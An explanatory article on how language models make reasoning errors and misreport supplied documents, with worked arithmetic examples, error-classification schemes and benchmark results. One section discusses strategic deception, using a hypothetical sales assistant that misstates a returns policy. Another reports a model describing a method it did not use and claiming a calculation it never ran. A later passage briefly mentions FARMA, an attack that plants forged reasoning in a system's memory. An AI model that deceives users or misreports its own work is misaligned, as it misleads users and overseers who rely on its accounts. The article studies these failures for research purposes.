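# Reasoning and contextual hallucinations in language models: derivations that fail and documents that are misreported

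## The two failures and the terms needed to describe them

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it is the core of chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers call fluent but unsupported text from a model a hallucination. The best-known hallucinations are invented facts, such as a wrong birthday or a court case that never happened. In two other kinds, the model makes an error at a single step in a chain of reasoning, or it misreports a document that its user supplied. These are easier to miss because most of the text around them is correct.

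A counting problem shows how the reasoning can fail. How many integers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by 6 or by 10? The range holds 166 multiples of 6 and 100 multiples of 10. Adding these counts includes the numbers divisible by both twice, so their count must be subtracted once. Those numbers are the multiples of 30, the least common multiple of 6 and 10, and there are 33 of them. The answer is 166 + 100 − 33 = 233.

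Now suppose a model uses the product, 6 × 10 = 60, where it needed the least common multiple. There are 16 multiples of 60 in the range, so the derivation ends 166 + 100 − 16 = 250. The method, the first two counts and the final arithmetic are correct. The answer also looks neater than the correct one, since 250 is exactly a quarter of 1000. But 30 is divisible by both 6 and 10 and is not a multiple of 60, so the total includes it twice, along with 16 other numbers.

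For the misreported document, take a short returns policy:

> Unopened equipment may be returned within 30 days of delivery. Opened equipment may be exchanged within 14 days at the manager's discretion. Custom orders are excluded.

A user asks what the policy allows, and a model replies that customers can return any equipment within 30 days. Someone who reads only the reply has no reason to doubt it, but the policy's 30-day return period doesn't cover equipment whose box has been opened. The customer can at most exchange that equipment, within 14 days and if the manager agrees.

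The wrong count is a *reasoning hallucination*, which is a derivation that contains an unsupported premise or an invalid step but that the model presents as sound. The wrong account of the policy is a *contextual hallucination*, which is a claim about supplied material, or attributed to it, that the material does not support. In both cases the model had everything it needed to answer correctly. These errors are hard for a reader to detect because a sound derivation and an accurate report would have looked much the same.

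### Tokens, traces and the context window

A model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word may be one token and a rare word several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. This randomness is one reason the same question can get different answers on different tries. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. A model's parametric memory is the set of facts it can reproduce from its weights alone. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes this memory as a side effect of learning to predict text.

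*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) rejects the explanation that models make errors because they commit themselves one word at a time. Humans also speak one word at a time, and the paper's mathematical argument for why trained models err does not rely on next-word prediction. There is also direct evidence that a model can plan ahead. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that an older Claude model had a rhyme ready before it began the second line of a couplet. The line normally ended in "rabbit", but when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

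Many current models write out intermediate steps before or alongside the answer. These steps are called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. They are ordinary tokens, and the model predicts later tokens partly from them, so a wrong 60 in the trace can affect every line after it.

Users cannot always see the trace. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, notes that the company's programming interface hides these tokens, although they take up space and cost money like any others. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, distinguishes a full trace, a summary and a hidden trace by what each lets an outsider check. With the full trace of the counting problem, a reader can see that the error is in the 60. A summary such as "added the multiples and subtracted the overlap" fits the correct and the broken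 derivation equally well. With only the answer, a reader can still find by counting that 250 is wrong, but cannot tell where the derivation failed.

An attached document reaches the model through the context window, which is all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's technical documentation, compares it to working memory and contrasts it with the much larger body of text used in training. The user's messages, the documents, the trace and the answer all count towards the window's limit, which is a million tokens for the largest current Claude models. The documentation warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills.

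A short document goes into the context window whole. For longer ones, most systems use retrieval, in which software cuts the document into passages, indexes them, and searches the index for passages that seem relevant to the question. Google's *File search* works this way, and Anthropic switches a user's project to retrieval when the uploaded material approaches the context limit. Some systems combine the two methods. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, that product places up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly in the window. If a single file is longer, only its beginning goes in, and the model searches for what it needs from the rest.

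"The model had the document" can mean that it had the whole text or only part of it. A three-sentence returns policy would fit in any context window. If the same sentences were deep in a long staff handbook, a search might retrieve the one about unopened equipment but not the one about custom orders. A model that then told a customer to send back an unopened custom order would be misreporting the handbook, even though its answer matched the passage it was given.

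### Hallucination relative to a reference

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) begins with a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would probably call this reply a hallucination because they check it against the passage, which it contradicts. One who studies general question answering would not, because they check it against real-world facts, and it is true.

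The proposed remedy is to make anyone who alleges a hallucination specify three things. The *reference world model*, $W$, fixes what counts as true for the task; it can be a document, a database, a chess position or the real world. The *view function*, $V$, fixes which part of that world the model can see. The *conflict policy*, $P$, settles which source wins when sources disagree. An evaluator then splits the output $y$ into its atomic claims, $C(y)$, meaning single statements that someone could check. Given the input $x$, each claim $c$ receives a value $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ of true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if and only if at least one claim in it is false:

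$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \;\text{ such that }\; T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

For the returns policy, $W$ is the policy text. The model sees all of it, and the text overrides anything the model has learned about how shops usually handle returns. Under this policy, the claim "Any equipment can be returned within 30 days" is false. For the counting problem, $W$ is arithmetic, and the false claim is that the numbers divisible by both 6 and 10 are the multiples of 60.

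The definition handles both examples, but it is too narrow in two respects. Suppose the model adds that refunds go to the customer's original card. The policy doesn't cover this, so the claim is "unknown", and Liu and colleagues do not automatically count unknown claims as hallucinations. Yu and colleagues would count this one, because they define hallucination as content that lacks support under the task's frame of reference. When an answer has to be based on a supplied document, missing support is itself the failure. In an open-ended search for facts it would not be, because failing to find a source does not make a claim false. The broader standard is better for documents because a customer may rely on the added claim and expect the money back on a card, even though the policy doesn't promise that.

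The other gap concerns reasoning. The step "6 and 10 are both even, therefore their common multiples are the multiples of 30" has a true premise and a true conclusion, but the inference is invalid, because 4 and 10 are also both even and their common multiples are the multiples of 20. A test that checks statements one at a time would miss this error unless the evaluator treats the "therefore" as a separate claim. A definition that covers both failures therefore has to count rules of inference as a possible source of support. In this sense, hallucination is generated content that lacks support under the standard the task sets, whether that standard is the world, a document or the rules of inference.

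*Factuality* is whether a claim is true of the world. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model fails on factuality because Jon Fosse won it.

*Source faithfulness* is whether the source document supports a claim, whether or not the claim is true. If the equipment shop's staff in practice took back anything within 30 days, opened or not, the model's reply would be true of the shop but still unfaithful to the policy. A model can also faithfully repeat a document's mistake. The section "When a document supports a claim" covers how to test a claim against the policy in full.

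*Process faithfulness* is whether the displayed reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Anthropic traced how a model added 36 and 59 internally. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced the correct answer, 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which is a valid way to add but not the one it had used. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it.

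Finding this out required tools for inspecting the model's internal activity, and the company says those tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Much of the work of checking a derivation can be done without knowing how the model computed its answer. For example, the 60 is an error whether or not the model actually used it to get 250.

### False memories and deception

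Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The fact was missing from the model's parametric memory, or stored too weakly to recover, and the model supplied a date anyway. The error involved no document to misreport and no derivation to get wrong. Kalai and colleagues connect such errors to how rarely facts occur in training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that data, they expect a model that has had only its initial training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

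Looking up the date would fix that kind of error, but a lookup wouldn't help with the returns policy, which was already in the context window, or with the 60. Another test from the same work is closer to the counting problem. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models of the time gave answers as high as 7, even though the word was in the question. In practice the categories can mix, since a derivation may go wrong because it relies on a misremembered theorem. The false memory then serves as an unsupported premise, one of the step failures classified in "Where a chain of reasoning breaks and how the error spreads".

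Calling a reply deceptive requires evidence of intent. Suppose the shop's sales assistant is a language model, and its unsupported "any equipment" reply helps to sell a printer. Yu and colleagues point out that a false answer does not establish intent, even when the model persists in it. Before calling the reply deception, they would want evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation.

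Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define deception more loosely, as any output that systematically induces false beliefs. They therefore classify hallucination as "behavioral deception", a side effect of training. For "strategic deception", however, they too require evidence about the process: that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects the output on that basis. Despite their different definitions, both groups would run much the same experiment on the sales assistant, asking it the question with a sales target in its instructions and again without one. A strategic explanation becomes more plausible if the error appears only when the target is present, and less plausible if the model also makes that kind of error when summarising a library's lending rules.

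*AI Deception* (2025) tries to avoid the question of intent by using a functional test. A false signal counts as deception if it reliably induces a false belief, leads the recipient to act on that belief, and benefits the sender. A single mistake that happens to sell a printer would not qualify, because the effect is not reliable. Yet the formal definition still compares the induced belief with what the sender believes, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why a language model's beliefs are hard to establish. A change of context easily alters the model's apparent beliefs, and it readily responds to a description of a situation by playing a role. Checking for a hallucination is easier, because anyone with the policy text can see that it does not support the reply, whatever the model's reason for writing it.

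### Whether a mistaken inference is a hallucination

Many people would just call the 60 a mistake. A student who made it would not be hallucinating, and some researchers want to avoid the term for reasoning errors for practical reasons. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) focus on what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, even when the instructions are identical. They distinguish confabulations from misconceptions learned in training, "lies" in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning, and say it is unhelpful to group them all together.

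Their detector shows why. It samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. If a model answers 250 every time, the meanings don't vary and the detector finds nothing. This is a good argument against using the label without subdividing it, though perhaps not against applying it to reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on mathematical word problems, where it does detect errors that vary from sample to sample. It misses errors that stay the same across samples, which can include invented facts as well as faulty reasoning.

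Liu and colleagues define hallucination differently and "do not call every wrong answer a hallucination". They exclude planning errors, in which a model has the facts right but chooses a poor course of action. Solving the counting problem by listing all 1000 integers would be a planning error. Asserting that the overlap consists of multiples of 60 is a false claim, so it counts as a hallucination under their definition.

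The first argument for the broad label is that a wrong answer of 250, stated confidently, gives the reader no more warning than an invented birthday. The label also helps with repairs. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) divide hallucinations into knowledge-based and logic-based ones, and count invalid inference among the latter. They pair the first kind mainly with retrieval and the second with methods that strengthen reasoning. Yu and colleagues likewise record both unsupported premises and invalid inferences, because either can produce the same wrong answer and the repair has to start in a different place for each.

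Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would restrict the word to confident incorrectness. A firmly stated 250 would count, although their own experiments cover only factual questions. They also use "confabulation" for an error that persists through every rephrasing of the question they try, which is close to the opposite of its meaning in the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, which Gal also co-wrote. They would call the sotorasib answer, right on some tries and wrong on others, a "semantic illusion".

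Because usage of "hallucination" is unsettled, the broad label is defensible as long as the qualifier is kept. "Reasoning hallucination" refers to an unsupported premise or an invalid step. It excludes a guess that the model marks as a guess and a slip that it corrects before answering. Without the qualifier, a detection rate for "hallucinations" could be based entirely on questions about birthdays and might not apply to reasoning errors.

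## Where a chain of reasoning breaks and how the error spreads

In the counting problem, the repair would start at the 60. Had the model instead misread the range as 1 to 10,000, its arithmetic could have been perfect, and the repair would have started with rereading the question. Yu and colleagues devised a scheme for recording such differences, called UIPCA after its five fields:

- *Unsupported premise* (U): the derivation relies on a statement that nobody gave, proved or properly sourced.
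- *Invalid inference* (I): a step's conclusion does not follow from the statements it uses.
- *Dependent reuse* (P, for propagation): a later step depends on a statement that the evaluator has already confirmed as wrong.
- *Contradiction between answer and trace* (C, for consistency): the final answer disagrees with the visible reasoning.
- *Unjustified release* (A, for action): the system gave its answer although a policy fixed beforehand required it to do something else, such as check the answer or decline.

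An evaluator marks each field 1 for a confirmed failure, 0 for a failure the evidence rules out, and ⊥ if the evidence is inconclusive. In the counting problem, the inference from "divisible by both 6 and 10" to "a multiple of 60" is invalid, and the subtraction relies on it. The answer, 250, agrees with the trace, so there is no contradiction. The release field is ⊥ because nobody set a policy.

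A wrong statement counts as reused only if a later step depends on it. If the model just repeats the statement, or writes it down and then drops it, the error has not spread.

### Two wrong answers that need different repairs

Yu and colleagues worked through two wrong answers from FINE-CoT, a benchmark of reasoning traces. In one, the model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. Replacing each factor with its own remainder keeps the numbers small without changing the result. Since 33 × 31 = 1023, the four factors leave remainders of 1, 24, 27 and 30. Then 24 × 27 = 648, which leaves 21, and 21 × 30 = 630, which leaves 3, the correct answer.

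The model gave the remainder of 1024 as 29 at its third step. It then gave three more wrong remainders, used them in later products, and ended with 27. This is an invalid inference with dependent reuse. The answer is consistent with the trace because the faulty working produced it.

Overwriting 27 with 3 would correct the answer but leave a derivation that doesn't lead to it. Correcting only the 29 would not be enough either, because other remainders are wrong too. If the 29 had been the only error, the result would have been 21, not 27. Repairing the derivation requires starting at the third step, rechecking the other remainders and recomputing every product that used one of them.

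In the other case, the model had to decide which of three statements are enough to determine a two-digit number. In steps 2 to 7 it showed correctly that statement I, combined with either II or III, gives 43. At step 8 it wrongly claimed that II and III are also enough without I. Both mean only that the first digit is one more than the second, which is true of nine numbers from 10 to 98. No later step used this claim, so the error did not spread. But the model then chose option C, which contradicts its valid results from steps 2 to 7, instead of the correct option, E.

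The number 54 refutes step 8, because it satisfies statements II and III just as 43 does. Removing step 8 does not correct the final answer, since the chosen option also conflicts with steps 2 to 7. Someone still has to find the option that matches the valid results. An automatic comparison of answer and trace would catch the wrong option here but miss the mistake in the remainder problem. A grader who looks only at final answers would mark both wrong without learning where to start correcting them. Such a grader would also pass a correct answer with a broken derivation, which is the subject of "Right answers reached by wrong reasoning".

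Neither case came with a release policy. If a rule had required someone to recalculate every number independently before release, the system would have had to hold back the 27. The rule would work even with the trace hidden. Releasing a correct answer that nobody had checked would also break it.

To test how consistently people can fill in such a record, two members of the laboratory independently labelled 48 traces with 334 steps. Yu and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.858 for reuse, 0.730 for invalid inferences and 0.653 for unsupported premises. The two labellers agreed on where the first error occurred, or that there was none, in 41 of the 48 traces. This agreement is decent, but the labellers were colleagues working from traces already divided into steps, and the division affects the result. Merging a correct operation with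 a faulty one makes it harder to say exactly where the error is, and an evaluator who assumes that every step depends on the one before will conclude that errors spread when they did not.

### False starting points

The premise field had the lowest agreement, and premises can go wrong in several ways. One is that the model misreads the problem. In graph colouring, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Suppose a user describes points A, B and C, with lines from A to B and from B to C. Two colours are enough, since A and C can share one. If the trace adds a line from A to C, the network needs three colours. The model can prove this correctly, but the proof is for a different network from the one the user described.

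Yu and colleagues cite graph-colouring experiments by Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) as an example of this pattern. Models invented lines that were not in the graph, then reasoned coherently from the wrong graph. Comparing each line in the trace with the list in the question would expose the error, but checking the logic would not. Because an invented line misreports the question, it is also a contextual hallucination.

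The false premise can also come from the user. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, measured how often models "prove" false theorems on request. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a language model turn each one into a plausible false statement. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined the statements and discarded any that were meaningless or too easy to recognize as false. In one example, the original problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version is to prove that it has none. Of the 504 problems in the final set, 321 require a proof and the rest require a final answer.

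A false statement has no valid proof, so any proof a model gives for one must contain an unsupported premise or an invalid step, even if the reader cannot find it. Of ten models tested on false statements, GPT-5 did best but still went along with the statement in 29.0% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2%, although it had the third-best score on the original problems. All ten models date from 2025, so these rates apply to that generation. Three calls to GPT-5-mini classified each response by majority vote, which matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 250 responses, so gaps of a few points between models mean little.

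Petrov and colleagues conclude that models accept false statements more readily when the problem is hard for them. GPT-5's results on proof problems fit this conclusion well. It accepted the false version of a problem in 21.5% of cases where it had solved the original and in 47.7% of cases where it had not. But GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false version about equally often whether it had solved the original (42.4%) or not (43.2%).

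Sometimes a model asserts a false premise even though it can state the fact correctly when asked. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave 2,500 problems to two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters each. When an answer was wrong, a larger model located the faulty step. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model turned the fact into a question, which the researchers asked the smaller model on its own. If the smaller model answered correctly, they concluded that the surrounding reasoning had caused the error, not a gap in the model's knowledge. Such cases made up nearly 70% of the hallucinated samples.

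This test probably overstates the influence of the surrounding text. A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so it might have got the fact right on a second attempt even with the same reasoning in front of it. Asking again both in the original context and in isolation would show whether the error came from the context or from this variation. In either case, a fresh attempt will often get the fact right, so looking it up is not the only possible repair. Hu and colleagues build on this by training models to favour steps that agree with other attempts at the same problem.

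### The compounding argument

A long derivation has more places for such errors to occur. A simple argument turns this into a forecast, and it rests on four premises:

1. A derivation has $n$ steps, and its conclusion is sound only if all of them are right.
2. Each step goes wrong with the same probability $e$.
3. Errors are independent, so getting one step right or wrong tells you nothing about the others.
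4. Nobody repairs an error once the model has made it.

It follows that

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the probability that every step is correct is about 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and under 1% for 500. The algebra is correct, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

The first premise is too strict for real traces, which contain abandoned attempts and redundant checks. If the answer depends on only 30 of the 100 steps, the relevant figure is 74%.

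Whether errors are independent matters more. Suppose a model writes 100 derivations of 100 steps each and gets 1% of all steps wrong. If all the errors fall in one derivation, the other 99 are sound, but if every derivation contains exactly one error, at a random step, none is sound. An average error rate of 1% per step is therefore compatible with anything from 0% to 99% of derivations being sound.

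Real errors are likely to cluster, because some problems are harder than others. If half the problems produce no errors and the other half produce them at 2% per step, the average is still 1% per step, but about 57% of the 100-step derivations are sound. The second premise also fails here, since the error rate differs from problem to problem.

There is an exact version of the formula that needs neither equal rates nor independence:

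$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} (1-e_k),$$

where $e_k$ is the probability that step $k$ is wrong given that every earlier step was right. Only first errors count in this version. In the remainder problem, the wrong products came from wrong remainders, and someone who counted each product as a new error would get an inflated error rate. Put into the simple formula, that rate would make long derivations look more hopeless than they are.

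The fourth premise makes the largest difference. If a check catches and corrects a share $r$ of errors before any later step uses them, the error rate per step falls from $e$ to $e(1-r)$:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = \bigl(1-e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

With $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 90%, the probability for 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. It still decays with length, falling to 37% at 1,000 steps, so catching nine errors in ten allows a derivation roughly ten times as long at the same probability.

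That calculation assumes that the check never makes a correct step wrong. If it does so to one correct step in a thousand, the 90% falls to about 82%. Adding a second check that catches 90% of errors would raise the original 90% to 99% if its misses are unrelated to those of the first. If both checks miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. Yu and colleagues warn that this can happen when a model reviews its own work, because it can start the review from the same false premise as the original.

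They rate the evidence that unchecked claims accumulate in real traces as "limited or mixed", because a longer trace offers more chances to correct an error as well as to make one. They propose an experiment that would start every run from the same initial trace, vary the number of unchecked claims and the amount of verification, and count both corrections and new errors.

### What happens to an error inside a trace

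Much therefore depends on how well models repair their own reasoning. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, examined this with questions about RFCs, the documents that specify internet protocols, because they form a closed body of knowledge in which every claim could be checked. When a model hallucinated an answer to a sound question, its reasoning trace contained an average of 53 claims, of which 6.7 were false. Traces behind correct answers averaged 37 claims, with one false claim in every four traces. The traces behind hallucinated answers also had about twice as many phrases like "but wait" and passages of explicit reflection.

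Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection reinforces errors. The counts alone can't establish this, because they sorted the traces by outcome. A model's limited knowledge of the subject could cause both the hesitation and the false answer.

Each question in another set contained three planted false statements. Even in the traces that ended in hallucination, the model corrected or rejected about three quarters of them. But these traces also contained about five false statements of the model's own. In some, the model recognised the planted error but then invented facts to support the user's version. Some of the proofs in BrokenMath may have come about in the same way.

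Lu and colleagues also tried to repair traces by editing them, but reversed the hallucinated outcome in only 22.5% of cases. Yu and colleagues urge caution with the rates from this experiment. A model can accept a correction at one step and still fail to carry it through to the answer, and the aggregate rates do not show how often a model recovers once it has accepted the edit. The experiment does show that correcting a step often does not fix the answer. In the remainder problem, for example, fixing the 29 would have left three wrong remainders in place.

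Reasoning traces also affect answers to questions that need no derivation. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked simple factual questions of models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Reasoning helped, and part of the benefit did not depend on the trace's content. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's trace with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy was still higher than with no reasoning. It rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The extra tokens apparently allowed the model to do more computation.

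The rest of the improvement came from the content of the reasoning trace. Gekhman and colleagues took a short list of facts from a trace and gave it to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in the chance that at least one of several sampled answers was right. Related facts seem to help the model find the fact required for the answer.

If true facts help in this way, false ones might do harm. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the intermediate facts in every trace, and found that traces with a hallucinated fact were substantially more likely to end in a hallucinated answer. Because the false facts occurred naturally, this association may not be causal. A model that knows little about an obscure village may get both the surrounding facts and the answer wrong for that reason alone. To test for causation, researchers would have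 to change one true fact in a trace to a false one, leave everything else alone and see whether the answer changes.

Yu and colleagues find direct evidence of reuse in one setting, an attack called FARMA, in which forged reasoning planted in a system's memory reappeared in its later work. This shows that reuse can happen, but not how often it happens without an attacker.

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how Qwen3 models of five sizes answered the same trivia questions with and without thinking. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all questions. The last column is the percentage of questions answered correctly without thinking that the model failed to answer correctly with thinking.

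| Parameters | Right without thinking, wrong with it | Wrong without thinking, right with it | Net gain | Correct direct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5.38 | 12.32 | 6.94 | 22% |
| 4 billion | 5.83 | 12.15 | 6.32 | 15% |
| 8 billion | 7.50 | 11.74 | 4.24 | 14% |
| 14 billion | 6.75 | 10.45 | 3.70 | 11% |
| 32 billion | 6.27 | 10.22 | 3.95 | 10% |

Thinking helped on balance at every model size, but every model also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without thinking. The 8-billion-parameter model lost about one in seven of its correct answers this way. The reasoning traces for these errors often contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure" and "but I'm getting confused". Wang and colleagues call the failure thinking-induced hallucination, though some of the losses may be chance, because two runs in the same mode would also disagree on some questions.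 Measuring that disagreement would show how many of the losses are due to thinking.

### From the trace into the weights

Yu and colleagues don't count an error as having spread within an answer if the model retracts it. Training can still make the model more likely to repeat the error in later answers. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a question, and training adjusts its weights to make the attempts with correct final answers more likely. The reward applies to the whole attempt, including the trace. If the model writes in its trace that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest", training also makes the false statement about Arizona more likely.

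Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested for this effect in six open models. They collected false statements from attempts that had earned a reward and turned each into a multiple-choice question with four options, one of them the false statement. On average, the models picked the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often after the relevant training step than before it. For false statements about questions that the models never trained on, the increase was 0.17 points, so it is unlikely that the models had simply become more confident in general. Retraction made almost no difference, with a gap of at most 0.18 points between retracted and unretracted statements in any model.

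Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that a model that picks a false statement from a list won't necessarily write it unprompted. They also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the false statements, and this too rose sharply after the training step. While the models memorised these false facts, their accuracy on trivia questions held back from training rose slightly, by 3.22% on average.

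Findings like these might suggest that training models to reason makes them less reliable about facts. Yu and colleagues looked for evidence of such a trade-off in 58 sources. They required a comparison in which one specified change, with everything else matched, raises reasoning ability $R$ by more than a set margin and lowers factual reliability $F$ by more than another:

$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta F < -\delta_F.$$

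None of the 58 sources contains one, even when the margins and statistical requirements are relaxed. In a typical near miss, researchers compared 12 pairs of systems before and after training for reasoning. All four pairs whose training combined worked examples with reinforcement learning improved on two sets of factual questions. The three pairs trained by reinforcement learning alone got worse on one of those sets. But the data, rewards and optimisation methods also differed between the systems, so nobody can tell which difference was responsible.

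Yu and colleagues treat the trade-off as unresolved. Almost nobody has run the matched experiment, so the lack of evidence does not show that training for reasoning is harmless. Atmakuru and Goyal's work appeared after the survey's cut-off of 30 August 2026, and it would not meet the standard either, because it has no separate measure of reasoning ability and accuracy on the test questions rose.

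### One sign error in three manuscripts

An error can also spread from one document to another. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by an unreleased internal model. The next day it withdrew three of them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The cause was a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

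In Yu and colleagues' terms, this is one invalid inference with dependent reuse, except that the reuse happened in other papers. The two dependent papers may not have contained any new mistakes, so a referee who accepted the construction could have checked every line and found nothing wrong.

OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, about 0.4%, after one day, but the share with errors could be higher. Only some of the manuscripts come with a formal proof, in which a computer checks every step. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a formal proof "could have issues". The withdrawals are also a poor basis for estimating how often the model makes mistakes, because treating them as three separate failures would count one error three times. The compounding formula has the same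 problem when applied to papers that build on each other.

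## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A mistake in reasoning can stay hidden much longer when the result is true, because a false result tends to be noticed when somebody uses it. In a well-known example from school arithmetic, a pupil reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom. The answer is correct, and the same trick correctly turns 26/65 into 2/5. But it also turns 13/32 into 1/2, and 13/32 is only about 0.41.

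Suppose the numerator has the digits $a$ and $b$, and the denominator has the digits $b$ and $c$. Crossing out $b$ leaves $a/c$, which is correct exactly when

$$\frac{10a+b}{10b+c}=\frac{a}{c}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad b(10a-c)=9ac.$$

Both sides of the second equation are 36 for 16/64, but they are 24 and 18 for 13/32. The trick works for only four of the 360 fractions below 1 that have this digit pattern and no zeros: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A pupil who used the trick would get full marks on a test of just those four without being able to simplify fractions.

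Other faulty rules give the right answer far more often. In the counting problem, the model subtracted the multiples of 6 × 10 instead of the multiples of 30, the least common multiple of 6 and 10. The same rule would give the right count for 3 and 10, because the least common multiple of two numbers that share no factor other than 1 is their product. About 61% of randomly chosen pairs of whole numbers meet this condition, so a model with this rule could answer most questions correctly on a test that used random pairs.

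A correct answer is still some evidence of sound reasoning, and its strength depends on how often unsound reasoning gets lucky. Let $s$ be the share of a model's derivations that are sound, and $g$ the share of its unsound derivations that reach the right answer anyway. If sound derivations always reach it, then

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{correct answer}) = \frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,g}.$$

If a model reasons soundly half the time and its unsound derivations reach the right answer 1% of the time, a correct answer raises the probability that its reasoning was sound from 50% to 99%. On a question with four options, unsound derivations might be right 25% of the time, and the probability rises only to 80%. On a yes-or-no question, it rises to about 67%. When the model is asked to prove a given true statement, the question already contains the conclusion, so any derivation that gets to the end has the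 "right answer", and the probability stays at 50%.

### Scoring answers and steps separately

*Answer accuracy* is the share of problems with a correct final answer. *Step validity* is the share with both a correct final answer and a derivation in which every step is correct. Most benchmarks report only answer accuracy, because measuring step validity requires a person or a machine to check the derivations.

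Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured both for a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. For each version of the model, human raters read the solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly and marked the first major mistake, if any. A step counted as a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if the model would have had to undo it to reach the correct solution.

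One version of the model was shown five worked examples and then trained only on whether its final answers were right. It answered 76.5% of the problems correctly, but 19.8% of those correct answers contained a faulty step. Out of 1,000 problems, that would be 765 correct answers, about 151 of them with faulty reasoning. The 19.8% is rough because the raters often disagreed. It would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

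That model is four years old, and grade-school problems no longer distinguish the best models from one another. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) use a program instead of human raters to check every step. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write, check or complete proofs in a very small logical language. The program allows minor slips of notation and reports the first real error. The problems are abstract, so a model can't solve them by recalling mathematics.

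They compare three models from 2025 on ProofGrid's basic proof-writing task and on MATH 500, a popular set of problems scored by final answer:

| Model | MATH 500, correct answers | ProofGrid, valid proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The two columns cover different problems, so the difference between them is not the share of MATH 500 answers reached by bad reasoning. But the table does show that answer scores can be a poor guide to whether a model can write a valid proof. DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by half a point on answers and by 45 points on proofs. Another model, o4-mini, had a reported score of 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a competition for school students, but scored 6% on a harder ProofGrid proof-writing task.

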